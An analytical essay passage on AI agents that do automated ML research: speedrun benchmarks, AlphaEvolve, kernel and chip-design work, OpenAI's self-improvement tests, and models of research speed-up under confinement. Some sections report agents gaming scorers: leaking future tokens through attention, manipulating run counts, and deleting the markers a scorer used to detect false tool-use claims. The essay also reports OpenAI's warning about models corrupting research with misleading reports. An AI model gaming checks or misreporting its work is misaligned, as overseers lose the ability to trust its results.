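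*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) found that AI agents struggled to re-implement improvements that people had already made, even with hints. In NanoGPT-Bench, a later test by the AI firm Intology, agents had about 2.7 days on eight chips and no internet access. They recovered less than 10% of the progress that people had made in five months, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. But in *Progress over Points* (2025), an automated search set a new best time by lowering the numerical precision of some calculations in the optimizer, the procedure that uses the slope of the loss to adjust the parameters. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, counted four official records that credit an AI agent alongside a person, and judged these contributions relatively shallow.

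Prime Intellect, a company that trains open AI models, ran a much larger experiment in August 2026. It gave 18 models a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time, in 153 runs that lasted up to eight days each, without internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, so it closed

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%

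of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% and the older GPT-5.5 only 8.1%. The contest differs from NanoGPT-Bench, so the jump from under 10% to 82% overstates the gain over time, but the spread between older and newer models on the same task is large.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes all resembled ones already in the literature, and nearly every model found the same changes. The models differed more in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. Weaker models abandoned an idea after a single run, or took a crash caused by their own bug as proof that the idea was bad. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and later retried ideas that had failed, since a change that did nothing under one recipe might help under another. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began to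 test pairs of changes that each worsened the result alone but improved it together.

This complicates the case against the premise, because some of what people call taste is skill at handling noisy measurements, and models are acquiring that skill on tasks that have a score. The lack of new methods may reflect a real limit, or only that people had already searched this contest thoroughly. Prime Intellect says it can't tell which.

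### Training on the score

If agents lack new ideas, developers might train them to have better ones by rewarding ideas that work. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to try this. One language model proposes ideas in English, a second turns each into changes to a program, and the system runs the program on a cluster of chips and returns its score. The researchers tried it on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and on the further training of a small model to answer mathematics questions.

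They first used the scores to guide a search. After an initial batch of 50 or 80 ideas, the model produced variants of those that had beaten the starting program, along with ideas meant to be completely new. Within ten rounds the search raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. On the speedrun it cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the best human entry took 2.1. Of the three models, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving its results as the search went on.

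Si and colleagues then trained a model on the scores by reinforcement learning. Its ideas improved on average, but its best idea did not. The model converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement, and its reasoning became shorter.

This is a natural result of rewarding the average. Suppose one model's ideas are each worth 1 point, while another's are worth 10 points one time in 100 and nothing otherwise. Their averages are 1 and 0.1, so training that maximises the average favours the first model. A laboratory that tries 100 ideas and keeps the best would prefer the second, which has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one idea worth 10 points.

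A different reward may help. In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), researchers trained one model to propose changes to the speedrun while another wrote the code. A relative reward led to a lower validation loss in a given time than a reward for raw speed. This is still optimisation of the same score, so it leaves open whether such training can produce the rare idea that changes how people build models.

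### When a better score is not a better method

Even where a scorer exists, researchers can't just keep whatever scores best, because the same recipe gives a slightly different loss on each run. Prime Intellect accepts a record only if the mean loss of eight runs is below 3.27859, because a recipe whose true mean is 3.28 would pass by luck only about once in a thousand attempts. In a normal distribution, that puts the threshold 3.09 standard errors below 3.28. The standard error of the mean is therefore about 0.00141 / 3.09 = 0.00046, and the standard deviation of a single run is √8 times that, or about 0.0013.

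If an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, with one run each, the luckiest will appear to lower the loss by about 0.003, because the best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. That is twice the margin that Prime Intellect requires from eight runs. A loop that tries each edit once and keeps every apparent improvement will therefore keep some edits that do nothing.

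Repeating the runs removes this error but not the problem of scale. The better recipe for a small test may be the worse one for a large run. Let C be the amount of computation, with C = 1 for the small test, and suppose the loss exceeds its lowest possible value by

2.0 × C^(−0.10) under recipe A, and 2.2 × C^(−0.12) under recipe B.

On the small test, A wins with the lower score, 2.0 against 2.2 for B. The scores are equal when C^0.02 = 1.1, at about 117 times the computation, and at 10,000 times B wins with 0.73 against 0.80. A loop that runs only the small test would discard B. The extra layers in the autoresearch example may have been a change like B, since five minutes was too short for a larger network to outperform a smaller one.

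Only some small-scale gains carry over to larger models. Karpathy's 20 changes helped a larger model, and METR notes that Muon, an optimizer from the speedrun, also worked on frontier models. But Clark reports that when a team of agents beat Anthropic's own baseline on a safety research problem, their method did not carry over to a production model. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from its contest would be useful in real training runs. Small tests help narrow down the ideas, but someone still has to decide which of the remaining ones to try in an expensive run.

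Agents can also raise a score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer. While Si and colleagues were developing their speedrun task, models several times changed the attention mechanism, the part of the network that draws on other tokens in the text, in a way that gave the network access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. This lowers the loss without teaching the network anything. Si and colleagues then made the final check reveal only one token at a time. In Prime Intellect's earlier runs, models had exploited being able to choose how many runs went into the statistical test, so the company fixed the number at eight and froze the program that checks the result. It then audited the new runs every hour, and stopped auditing after hundreds of reports showed no cheating. People can therefore build good scorers, but in both cases they had to notice the flaw first.

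Finally, a scorer may leave out something that users need. METR (2025) gave agents 18 real tasks from two large software projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects could not use as it was, because of poor tests, formatting or general quality. Those agents date from early 2025 and current ones write better code, but any fixed list of tests can still miss something users need.

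### Letting people do the unscored parts

A defender of the objection can accept all of this and reply that people will do what the AI can't. A researcher chooses the question, the AI writes and runs the experiments, and the researcher decides what the results mean. Goedecke, a self-described enthusiastic amateur, worked this way when he tried to train the best language model he could in five minutes. OpenAI's coding agent Codex changed the training script, did three or four runs in about 20 minutes, and suggested two or three things to try next. He picked one or, very occasionally, proposed his own.

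The reply is enough to keep the objection viable, because the objection does not depend on an AI doing research alone. But accepting the reply means accepting that the first premise is false if it means that research as a whole is code with a score. The premise must be weakened to say that engineering and measurement make up a large part of the work. People still do the rest at their own speed, so how much the whole process speeds up depends on how long their part takes, a question left to the third premise.

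Researchers' part in the work may also grow. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight cases in which agents updated and sped up old scientific programs. Much of the work moved from writing code to verifying the results. If agents run 100 experiments overnight, a researcher still has to interpret 100 results.

Confinement makes this division of labour stricter than Goedecke's. Codex gave him suggestions in English, which a rule allowing only checkable output would forbid. If the rule allows anything with an automatic score, the loss is modest, because an agent can still express an idea by editing the program, and the researcher can read the edit. The loss is much greater if the rule allows only proved programs, because people would have to propose every change to the training recipe and run every trial themselves,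 as with the training schedule described earlier.

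## Code-writing systems that have already improved AI training

The objection's second premise is that an AI limited to checkable software work can do much of machine learning research. Several companies already use AI to write programs and design circuits that make AI cheaper to train or run, and they keep only the results that pass an automatic check. Most gains measured on production systems are modest. Nearly all the gains, in production or not, came from general-purpose models, so they are better evidence of what AI can achieve on checkable tasks than of what a narrow model could do.

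### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is probably the system in industrial use that comes closest to an AI confined to code and mathematics. It produces programs and uses an automatic scorer to decide which ones it keeps. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a generator, which is a language model that changes some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, typically provided by the user, that scores the new versions.

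To set up AlphaEvolve, a programmer has to supply instructions for the task, a starting program and the evaluator, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps.

1. It draws earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. The language model proposes changes to the code.
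3. The system compiles each new program and runs the evaluator on it.
4. It ranks the results and adds only the best correct programs to the database.

Unlike Karpathy's autoresearch loop, which keeps only the current version of a program, AlphaEvolve keeps many, because a slower program may be a few changes away from becoming the fastest. It can divide the programs into "islands" that evolve separately, so that one early success does not take over the whole search. It can also sort programs by features such as length or complexity and keep the best of each kind.

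The evaluator can be the hardest part to get right. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery. The experts spent many months finding the unstated constraints and scoring methods that would guide the system to valid solutions. Much of what they needed to specify became clear only after they saw early results.

### What AlphaEvolve saved Google

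Google applied the system to its own computing, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) summarises three of the results.

The first improvement was in scheduling. Google's data centres use software called Borg to assign jobs to machines. A poor assignment can leave resources unusable, for example by filling a machine's memory while half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a short function that rates how well each machine suits a job, and this recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google can use that capacity for AI research or for anything else.

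AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, Google's main family of language models. Such a kernel works through the matrices in blocks, or tiles. With square tiles of side b, a simple kernel that multiplies two n × n matrices fetches about

2n³ / b

numbers from slow memory, and it needs room for three tiles, or 3b² numbers, in fast memory. Doubling b halves the fetching but quadruples the room needed. In practice the best tile also depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the tiles. Nobody told it how the hardware worked, but it received the running time of each attempt, and its rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the one human experts had designed.

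Google said this cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. By the earlier formula, making a kernel 1.23 times as fast saves 0.187f of the chip time, where f is the kernel's share of the run. For the saving to be 1%, f must be about 0.05, so AlphaEvolve made a large improvement to about a twentieth of the work. A 1% saving on a $100 million run is $1 million. To halve the cost, Google would need 69 such savings, each worth 1% of the remaining cost.

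The third result was a change to an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's AI chip. AlphaEvolve found redundant logic in a design that engineers had already heavily optimised, and it wrote the change in Verilog, a standard language for describing circuits.

A rule allowing any task that can be scored automatically would have permitted all three results, but the language model that produced them was not narrow. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* contrasts AlphaEvolve with DeepMind's earlier AlphaTensor, which used a specialised network trained by reinforcement learning to find faster ways to multiply matrices. AlphaEvolve uses a general language model such as Gemini, whose knowledge comes from broad training data. That breadth lets one system work on schedulers, kernels and circuits. AlphaTensor is better evidence that a narrow system can contribute to AI computing, but it worked on only one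 kind of problem.

Other developers can now build similar systems without Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version, tested with models whose parameters anyone can download. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. These benchmarks were algorithmic puzzles rather than production kernels, so the results provide little evidence about whether the system could repeat the savings at Google.

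### Kernels, and what a speed-up is measured against

Meta built KernelEvolve to write kernels for the different kinds of AI chip in its data centres. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads, and development that takes hours instead of weeks. In one case study, the system fused a matrix multiplication with a normalisation, an operation that rescales numbers to a standard range. Two separate kernels would write the product to slow memory and read it back, whereas a fused kernel can keep it on the chip. Human experts might have thought of the fusion, but KernelEvolve automates the lengthy trial and error needed to find tile sizes that make it worthwhile.

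These speed-ups are larger than the one at Google, but a speed-up means little without its baseline. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) compares each new kernel with the best one already in production use. The score is the geometric mean, over a set of n workloads, of the old running time divided by the new:

speed-up = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n), where r = t_base / t_kernel.

If a kernel is twice as fast as the baseline on one workload and half as fast on another, the ordinary average of the speedups, 2 and 0.5, is 1.25, which wrongly suggests an overall improvement. The geometric mean is 1, which correctly indicates no overall change.

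In one task, the agents start from an attention kernel that runs at 0.17 times the speed of FlashAttention-4, a leading attention kernel. An agent that only matched FlashAttention-4 could claim a 5.9-fold speed-up (1 / 0.17) over its starting point, but anyone already using FlashAttention-4 would gain nothing.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's training-code task, in which the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times to 52 times within a year. Code that experts had already tuned would not have enough waste to allow a 52-fold speed-up, so the starting program must have left plenty of room for improvement. The task used a small model on an ordinary processor, so the result doesn't show that Claude could make a frontier training run 52 times as fast, or even twice as fast.

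But the models did exceed the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic expects a person to achieve on this task within a working day. The product is a program and the score is its running time, so a rule confining AI to automatically scored work would permit this task, although the Claude models that did it were general-purpose.

Experiments on kernels often give the AI much more freedom than a safety proposal would. *AVO* (2026) evolves attention kernels with an ordinary coding agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and was not modified for the task. The developers gave the agent a scoring function and a collection of technical knowledge, and compared its kernels with FlashAttention-4 and NVIDIA's closed-source kernel. The Claude Code agent that *Evolving Agent Teams* uses for comparison can edit files, run system commands and call the compiler itself.

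Developers could probably withdraw most of this freedom. In AlphaEvolve, the language model proposes code, and separate software compiles it, runs it and returns a score. A confined kernel writer could work the same way behind a much stricter barrier. It could no longer investigate a slow kernel with tools it chose, and it is unclear how much speed would be lost as a result.

### Circuits for AI chips

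Chip design also begins as code. Engineers describe how values move between storage elements on each tick of the chip's clock, and software turns the description into logic gates. They judge the result by its power, performance and area (PPA). A smaller circuit leaves room for more circuits on the same chip, and one that uses less power is cheaper to run.

OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) describes its work with the chip maker AMD. OpenAI's model rewrote circuit code for AMD's flagship GPU, the type of chip on which most companies train AI, and improved PPA (power, performance and area) by up to 14% over heavily optimised baselines. OpenAI estimates that this amounts to about a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has already included some of the changes in a design that it sent for manufacturing. AMD also verified single-digit percentage gains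 in key blocks of its next flagship CPU, a general-purpose processor.

The model used design software from Synopsys to verify that each rewrite preserved the circuit's behaviour. This is an unusually favourable case for checking, because nobody has to write a new specification. The old circuit serves as the specification, and the condition to check is

for every permitted sequence of inputs, new circuit output = old circuit output.

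If a circuit's timing changes, the condition has to allow for the delay. Engineers can prove that the circuit meets the condition or gather evidence by simulating many inputs. OpenAI doesn't say which method it used for AMD's designs. A circuit with such a proof would satisfy even a rule that admits only proved output.

*KI optimiert KI-Chips*, an article on the German hardware site Hardwareluxx, points out that the 14% applies to individual circuit blocks and does not mean the whole GPU is 14% faster. If a block takes up a fifth of the chip and shrinks by 14%, the chip shrinks by 2.8%. The gain also arrives late, because a factory must make the chips and a company must install them before anyone can train a model on them.

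OpenAI has used its models to help design Jalapeño, its first AI chip, since early 2025, starting with o3-mini. A redesign of one multiplier reduced its area by about 15% and its delay from two clock cycles to one. OpenAI estimates that, over the whole project, changes proposed by its models reduced the area of standard circuit cells by about 13% in the unit that handles parallel computing tasks and 10% in the unit that multiplies matrices. Engineers confirmed the optimisations on the manufactured chip.

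In the Tom's Hardware article *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said that chips used to take roughly 18 months to two years. The Jalapeño chip went from the first circuit code to the final design for the factory in nine months. Ho credits AI but also stresses the skill of the engineers who guided it. No second team did the same job without AI, so nobody can say how much of the time saved came from the models.

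Jalapeño is made for inference (running a trained model). According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, its fastest number format may not be precise enough for training, so the chip probably does little for the main training run. It could still help AI development, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate a large number of answers, and agents that write code and run experiments also need inference.

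To compare its models at chip design, OpenAI gave them two small open-source processors and asked for higher throughput, the number of instructions completed per second. The score multiplies two quantities:

throughput = instructions per clock cycle × clock cycles per second.

A design change can improve either instructions per cycle or clock speed while harming the other. A processor that completes 0.5 instructions per cycle at 400 million cycles per second has a throughput of 200 million instructions per second. If a redesign raises instructions per cycle to 0.7 but slows the clock to 250 million cycles per second, throughput falls to 175 million. OpenAI checked each design in simulation and gave a score of zero to any that failed or used more than 16 times the original area. GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest large model, had the highest average score on both processors at a budget of about 112,000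 tokens per run.

In a second task, the models designed each processor from written requirements, and all five scored higher than when they improved the existing design. OpenAI says this is partly because a model starting afresh could leave out performance counters and extra instructions that the original processors had. The tests did not require these features, so a model could omit them without penalty. The sorting routine that returns an empty list relies on the same kind of gap in testing. OpenAI says that requiring the features, limiting the area more tightly and checking the timing after physical layout would make the test more like real chip design.

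None of this work shows what a model limited to circuits could do. Ho says that the Jalapeño team mostly used Codex and OpenAI's Sol models and was moving to Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises Astra for slides, spreadsheets and legal work as well as code. OpenAI did not disclose which models were used in the AMD project, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that they may not have been standard versions of GPT. OpenAI and Synopsys are now training GPT-Synopsys, a model meant to use chip design tools as expert designers do. Its results may eventually show how much specialisation helps, but a specialised version of a general model would still not be limited to circuits.

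### OpenAI's tests for self-improvement

AI companies also test whether their models could help build better models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has a section on AI self-improvement. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the section's descriptions of five tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | What it produces | Could a program score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
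| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why an OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs | An explanation | Only against a known cause |
| KernelGen 1P | Make a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip without changing its output | A kernel | Yes, with a timer and a comparison of outputs |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set accuracy in less time | A training program | Yes |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model on a given task, within a fixed budget of time and compute | A further trained model | Yes |
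| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from a competition | Predictions | Yes, on examples kept out of training |

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "High" threshold for self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before a model at this level is released. Astra is the first such model that OpenAI has released to outside users.

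Mowshowitz calls the NanoGPT result "a huge jump" and takes it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from being little help on a task to being very helpful. He doubts the five tests alone give a great picture, but thinks they are good enough when combined with experience using the model inside the company. He would also like OpenAI to look harder at scores that went down.

A program can score the output of four of the five tests. OpenAI therefore measures a danger it takes seriously largely through work that a loose form of confinement would permit. This confinement would probably stop an AI from debugging experiments as the first test requires, because the output is an explanation in English, but the AI could still submit corrected code. PostTrainBench Lite is a borderline case because its output is a further trained model, which consists of parameters that nobody can read. The confined AI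 could instead write the training program for its owners to run.

Requiring proofs would exclude far more. A kernel would pass if it came with a proof that its output stays within the permitted rounding error, but the other three scored tests depend on how well a model performs after training, which the AI would have to show by measurement.

The tests also provide little evidence of whether a model that can do this work would do it honestly. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI on how a model could corrupt research that later decisions rely on, such as by altering evaluation code, generating unsuitable training data or giving researchers misleading accounts of experiments. OpenAI warns that such contributions may look like ordinary work and could pass automated checks and human review. Confinement would block the misleading accounts, but a faulty evaluation program could still pass a weak set of tests.

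### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model tools and instructions. That program is ordinary code, so the agent can edit it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Because such a proof is impractical for almost any interesting change, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

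The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has it modify its own code, and scores the new agent on programming problems. New agents that still work join the archive, even if they score worse than their parents, because a later change may build on them. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has problems in several programming languages. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and began producing several solutions and choosing among them. These gains came from changes to the code around the language model, and the model itself stayed the same.

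For self-improvement to be recursive, the improved agent must also be better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a version of their system in which the original agent made all the modifications. This version did worse than the full system, which suggests that the later agents had become better at modifying agents. This is only modest evidence, because the scores measured how well an agent fixes software, and the researchers assumed that this skill carries over to improving agents. A more direct test would give an early agent and a late one the same program to improve, with the same budget, and compare the results.

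Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments but again used a general-purpose language model. When they asked one agent to stop falsely claiming to have used tools, it cheated by removing the markers their scorer used to detect these claims. A confinement rule would need a scorer that the agent cannot edit, as in autoresearch. With that precaution, a rule based on scores would let the agent hand over an improved version of its own program, which its owners could run with any language model and permissions they chose.

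## How faster coding becomes faster AI progress

The objection's third premise is that doing the research faster makes AI progress materially faster. An AI that writes programs ten times as fast as people will not make AI progress ten times as fast, because research also needs decisions, experiments and chips. A few simple models from computing and economics show how much faster progress is likely to be.

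### The work that AI does not speed up

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Here p is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, k is the speedup of that part, and S is the speedup of the whole job. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 60 of them spent writing and debugging code, so p = 0.6. If an AI does this part ten times as fast, it takes 6 days. The other 40 days don't change, so the project takes 46 days and S is about 2.2. Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would take 40 days, so S can never exceed 2.5. The earlier formula for the chip time saved by a faster kernel is the same law, written as a saving instead of a speedup.

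Once coding is fast, making it faster still does little to speed up the whole project. If the AI can speed up 60% of the work (p = 0.6), making that work 100 times faster instead of 10 (k) raises the overall speedup (S) only from 2.2 to 2.5. Raising p to 0.8, with k still at 10, raises S to 3.6. Confinement mostly limits p. If a rule allowing only proved programs left the AI with a fifth of the work, the whole project could never go more than 1.25 times as fast, however good the AI became.

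The law assumes that the stages happen one after another and that people keep doing the same mix of work. Neither assumption quite holds in research. A researcher can read results while an agent writes the next program, and when code takes less effort to write, she may build tools or try variants she would once have skipped. She may also have much more code to review.

### From written code to released software

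Data on ordinary software development show how large this loss can be. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised activity, measured in commits (the bundles of changes that developers record), by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. With all the tools together, developers produced 17 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and made 1.3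 times as many releases.

The contrast between 180% and 30% slightly overstates the gap between commits and releases. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* notes that the figure for releases excludes agents that work alone, because they cannot release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose to 2.4 times their old level and releases to 1.3 times. Amdahl's law would give the same rise in releases if the accelerated part had made up about 40% of the work.

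Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to people still having to review changes and prepare releases. They also found that the number of new apps rose in four app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

The study by Demirer and colleagues is only indirect evidence about AI research. Researchers can learn from a training script that has no customers and may never be released, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply to other fields. Their study still makes it hard to infer faster AI progress from a count of lines or commits. It also suggests an odd advantage of confinement. If human review delays software, a program that comes with an accepted proof should need less review, so a strict rule might make each line of the AI's permitted code more useful.

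### Researchers and chips

Amdahl's law treats the remaining work as fixed. In AI research, much of what remains is waiting for experiments, and researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

F = (γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

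F is research output, K is research compute, L is labour from people and AI together, and γ is the weight given to compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. At σ = 0, they are useful only in a fixed ratio, like left and right shoes. When σ is above 1, extra labour alone can raise output without limit.

With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes

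F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L).

If K and L both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times the labour on the same chips gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, and even unlimited labour gives no more than 2. In this special case the arithmetic is that of Amdahl's law with p = 0.5. The result depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity σ | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
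| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | No limit |

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort in software, though they did not study chips. The value of 2.58 comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), an attempt to measure the same elasticity between research compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

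The method infers the elasticity, σ, from how firms respond to prices. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a firm that minimises its costs will use more compute per researcher. If the relative price of labour rises by 10% and the firm uses about 20% more compute per researcher, σ is about 2. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the four companies greatly increased the amount they used per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which means that researchers and compute can easily be substituted for each other.

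Whitfill and Wu then changed what they counted. A laboratory may need experiments close to the size of its largest models, and those models have grown enormously. So they replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford,

E = x × K / T,

where T is the compute used to train its frontier models and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If experiments a thousandth of the full size are good enough, x is 1,000. With this change σ came out at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

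The two results come from the same spending. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while frontier training runs grow a thousandfold. Compute is then ten times cheaper, but a frontier-sized experiment costs a hundred times as much. If wages have risen much less than that and the company now spends a larger share of its budget on chips, its behaviour can be read in two ways. Either it bought more compute because compute had become cheap, in which case chips were replacing people, or it kept paying for frontier-sized experiments even though they had become very expensive, which suggests that people could not replace them.

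Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no year-by-year data on research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, which puts it below the threshold at which chips begin to cap research output. They conclude that it isn't obvious which version is right.

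### Getting more from the same chips

People who expect a large speed-up despite the shortage of compute argue, among other things, that more labour can make better use of existing chips. An agent that reads every log can stop a failed run after ten minutes instead of ten hours, and one that checks the code beforehand can prevent the failure. Careful design also yields more information from each run. These gains are real but limited, because a laboratory that wastes a third of its chip time can get at most 50% more useful chip time by eliminating the waste.

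Another reply is to run smaller experiments. In the formula for E, better extrapolation from them raises x, so the same chips give more useful results. Prime Intellect's experiments suggest that models are getting better at designing and repeating small runs, but it is uncertain how many of the results would hold in a large run.

AI can also make the programs more efficient, which has the same effect as adding chips. If faster kernels let each experiment finish in 80% of the time, K rises from 1 to 1.25. With ten times the labour and σ = 0.5, output rises from 1.8 to 2.2, and the ceiling on output rises from 2 to 2.5. Kernel writing is among the tasks best suited to a confined AI, so confinement does little to limit these gains.

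The effect is weaker if only near-frontier experiments count. As Whitfill and Wu note, a better algorithm improves the training run and the experiments in the same proportion, so K/T does not change. A company that uses the improvement to train a more capable model can run no more experiments at the new frontier than it could at the old one. It can run more only if it keeps some of the saved compute out of the main training run.

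Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a further reason to doubt small experiments. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same validation loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

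Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend holds up to the scale of 2023 training runs, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more text contributes another factor of 3.7, and smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, they compare the logarithms. By that measure, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total.

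If this is right, the ideas that drive progress are typically like recipe B in the earlier example, which did worse in the small test but better in the large one. An AI that wrote a thousand good training programs a day would still have to wait for the results of large runs to find out which mattered.

But Gundlach and colleagues reached their conclusion with models of no more than 29 million parameters. They could see the transformer's advantage grow with model size, so a patient researcher with few chips might be able to do the same for a new design. Extrapolating from small models is risky, though. The rule for model size that developers later abandoned also came from experiments, and researchers traced its error partly to the small scale of those experiments. The estimate of 352 could be wrong in the same way, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to the slope they measured.

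Their accounting also leaves out much of what a confined AI does well. It counts arithmetic operations, so it misses gains from kernels that perform the same operations faster. It stops in 2023 and excludes the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. It is therefore a good reason to expect new training recipes to need large experiments, but it provides little evidence about the value of faster code.

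### When progress speeds itself up

So far the AI has given a fixed amount of help. If it improves the software that AI runs on, however, the same chips can do more AI work, including more AI research. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. A standard equation for its growth is

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β).

The left side is the speed at which A rises. R is research effort and δ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the progress, and less than 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

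Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that R rises in proportion to A. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time only if λ is greater than β, that is, if

r = λ/β > 1.

The ratio r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency speeds up research enough that the next one takes less time, so progress accelerates without new hardware. Progress slows if r is below 1, because each doubling takes longer than the last. For example, if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 10.7 and 9.5 months with r = 1.2, or 14.3 and 17.0 months with r = 0.8.

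Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has produced some of the best-known estimates of r. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists two of these. Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4, while Davidson and Houlden, using computer vision data, estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Estimates by other researchers include 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models.

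Most of these ranges include values on both sides of 1, so they don't settle whether progress would accelerate. More data of the same type would not fix the estimates' other problems. Forethought's estimates use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can run depends on inference efficiency. The underlying equation also lets the number of researchers substitute for their quality. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Finally, the historical gains came while training runs were growing about fourfold a year. If most gains appear only at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, that record overstates what research would achieve with hardware held fixed.

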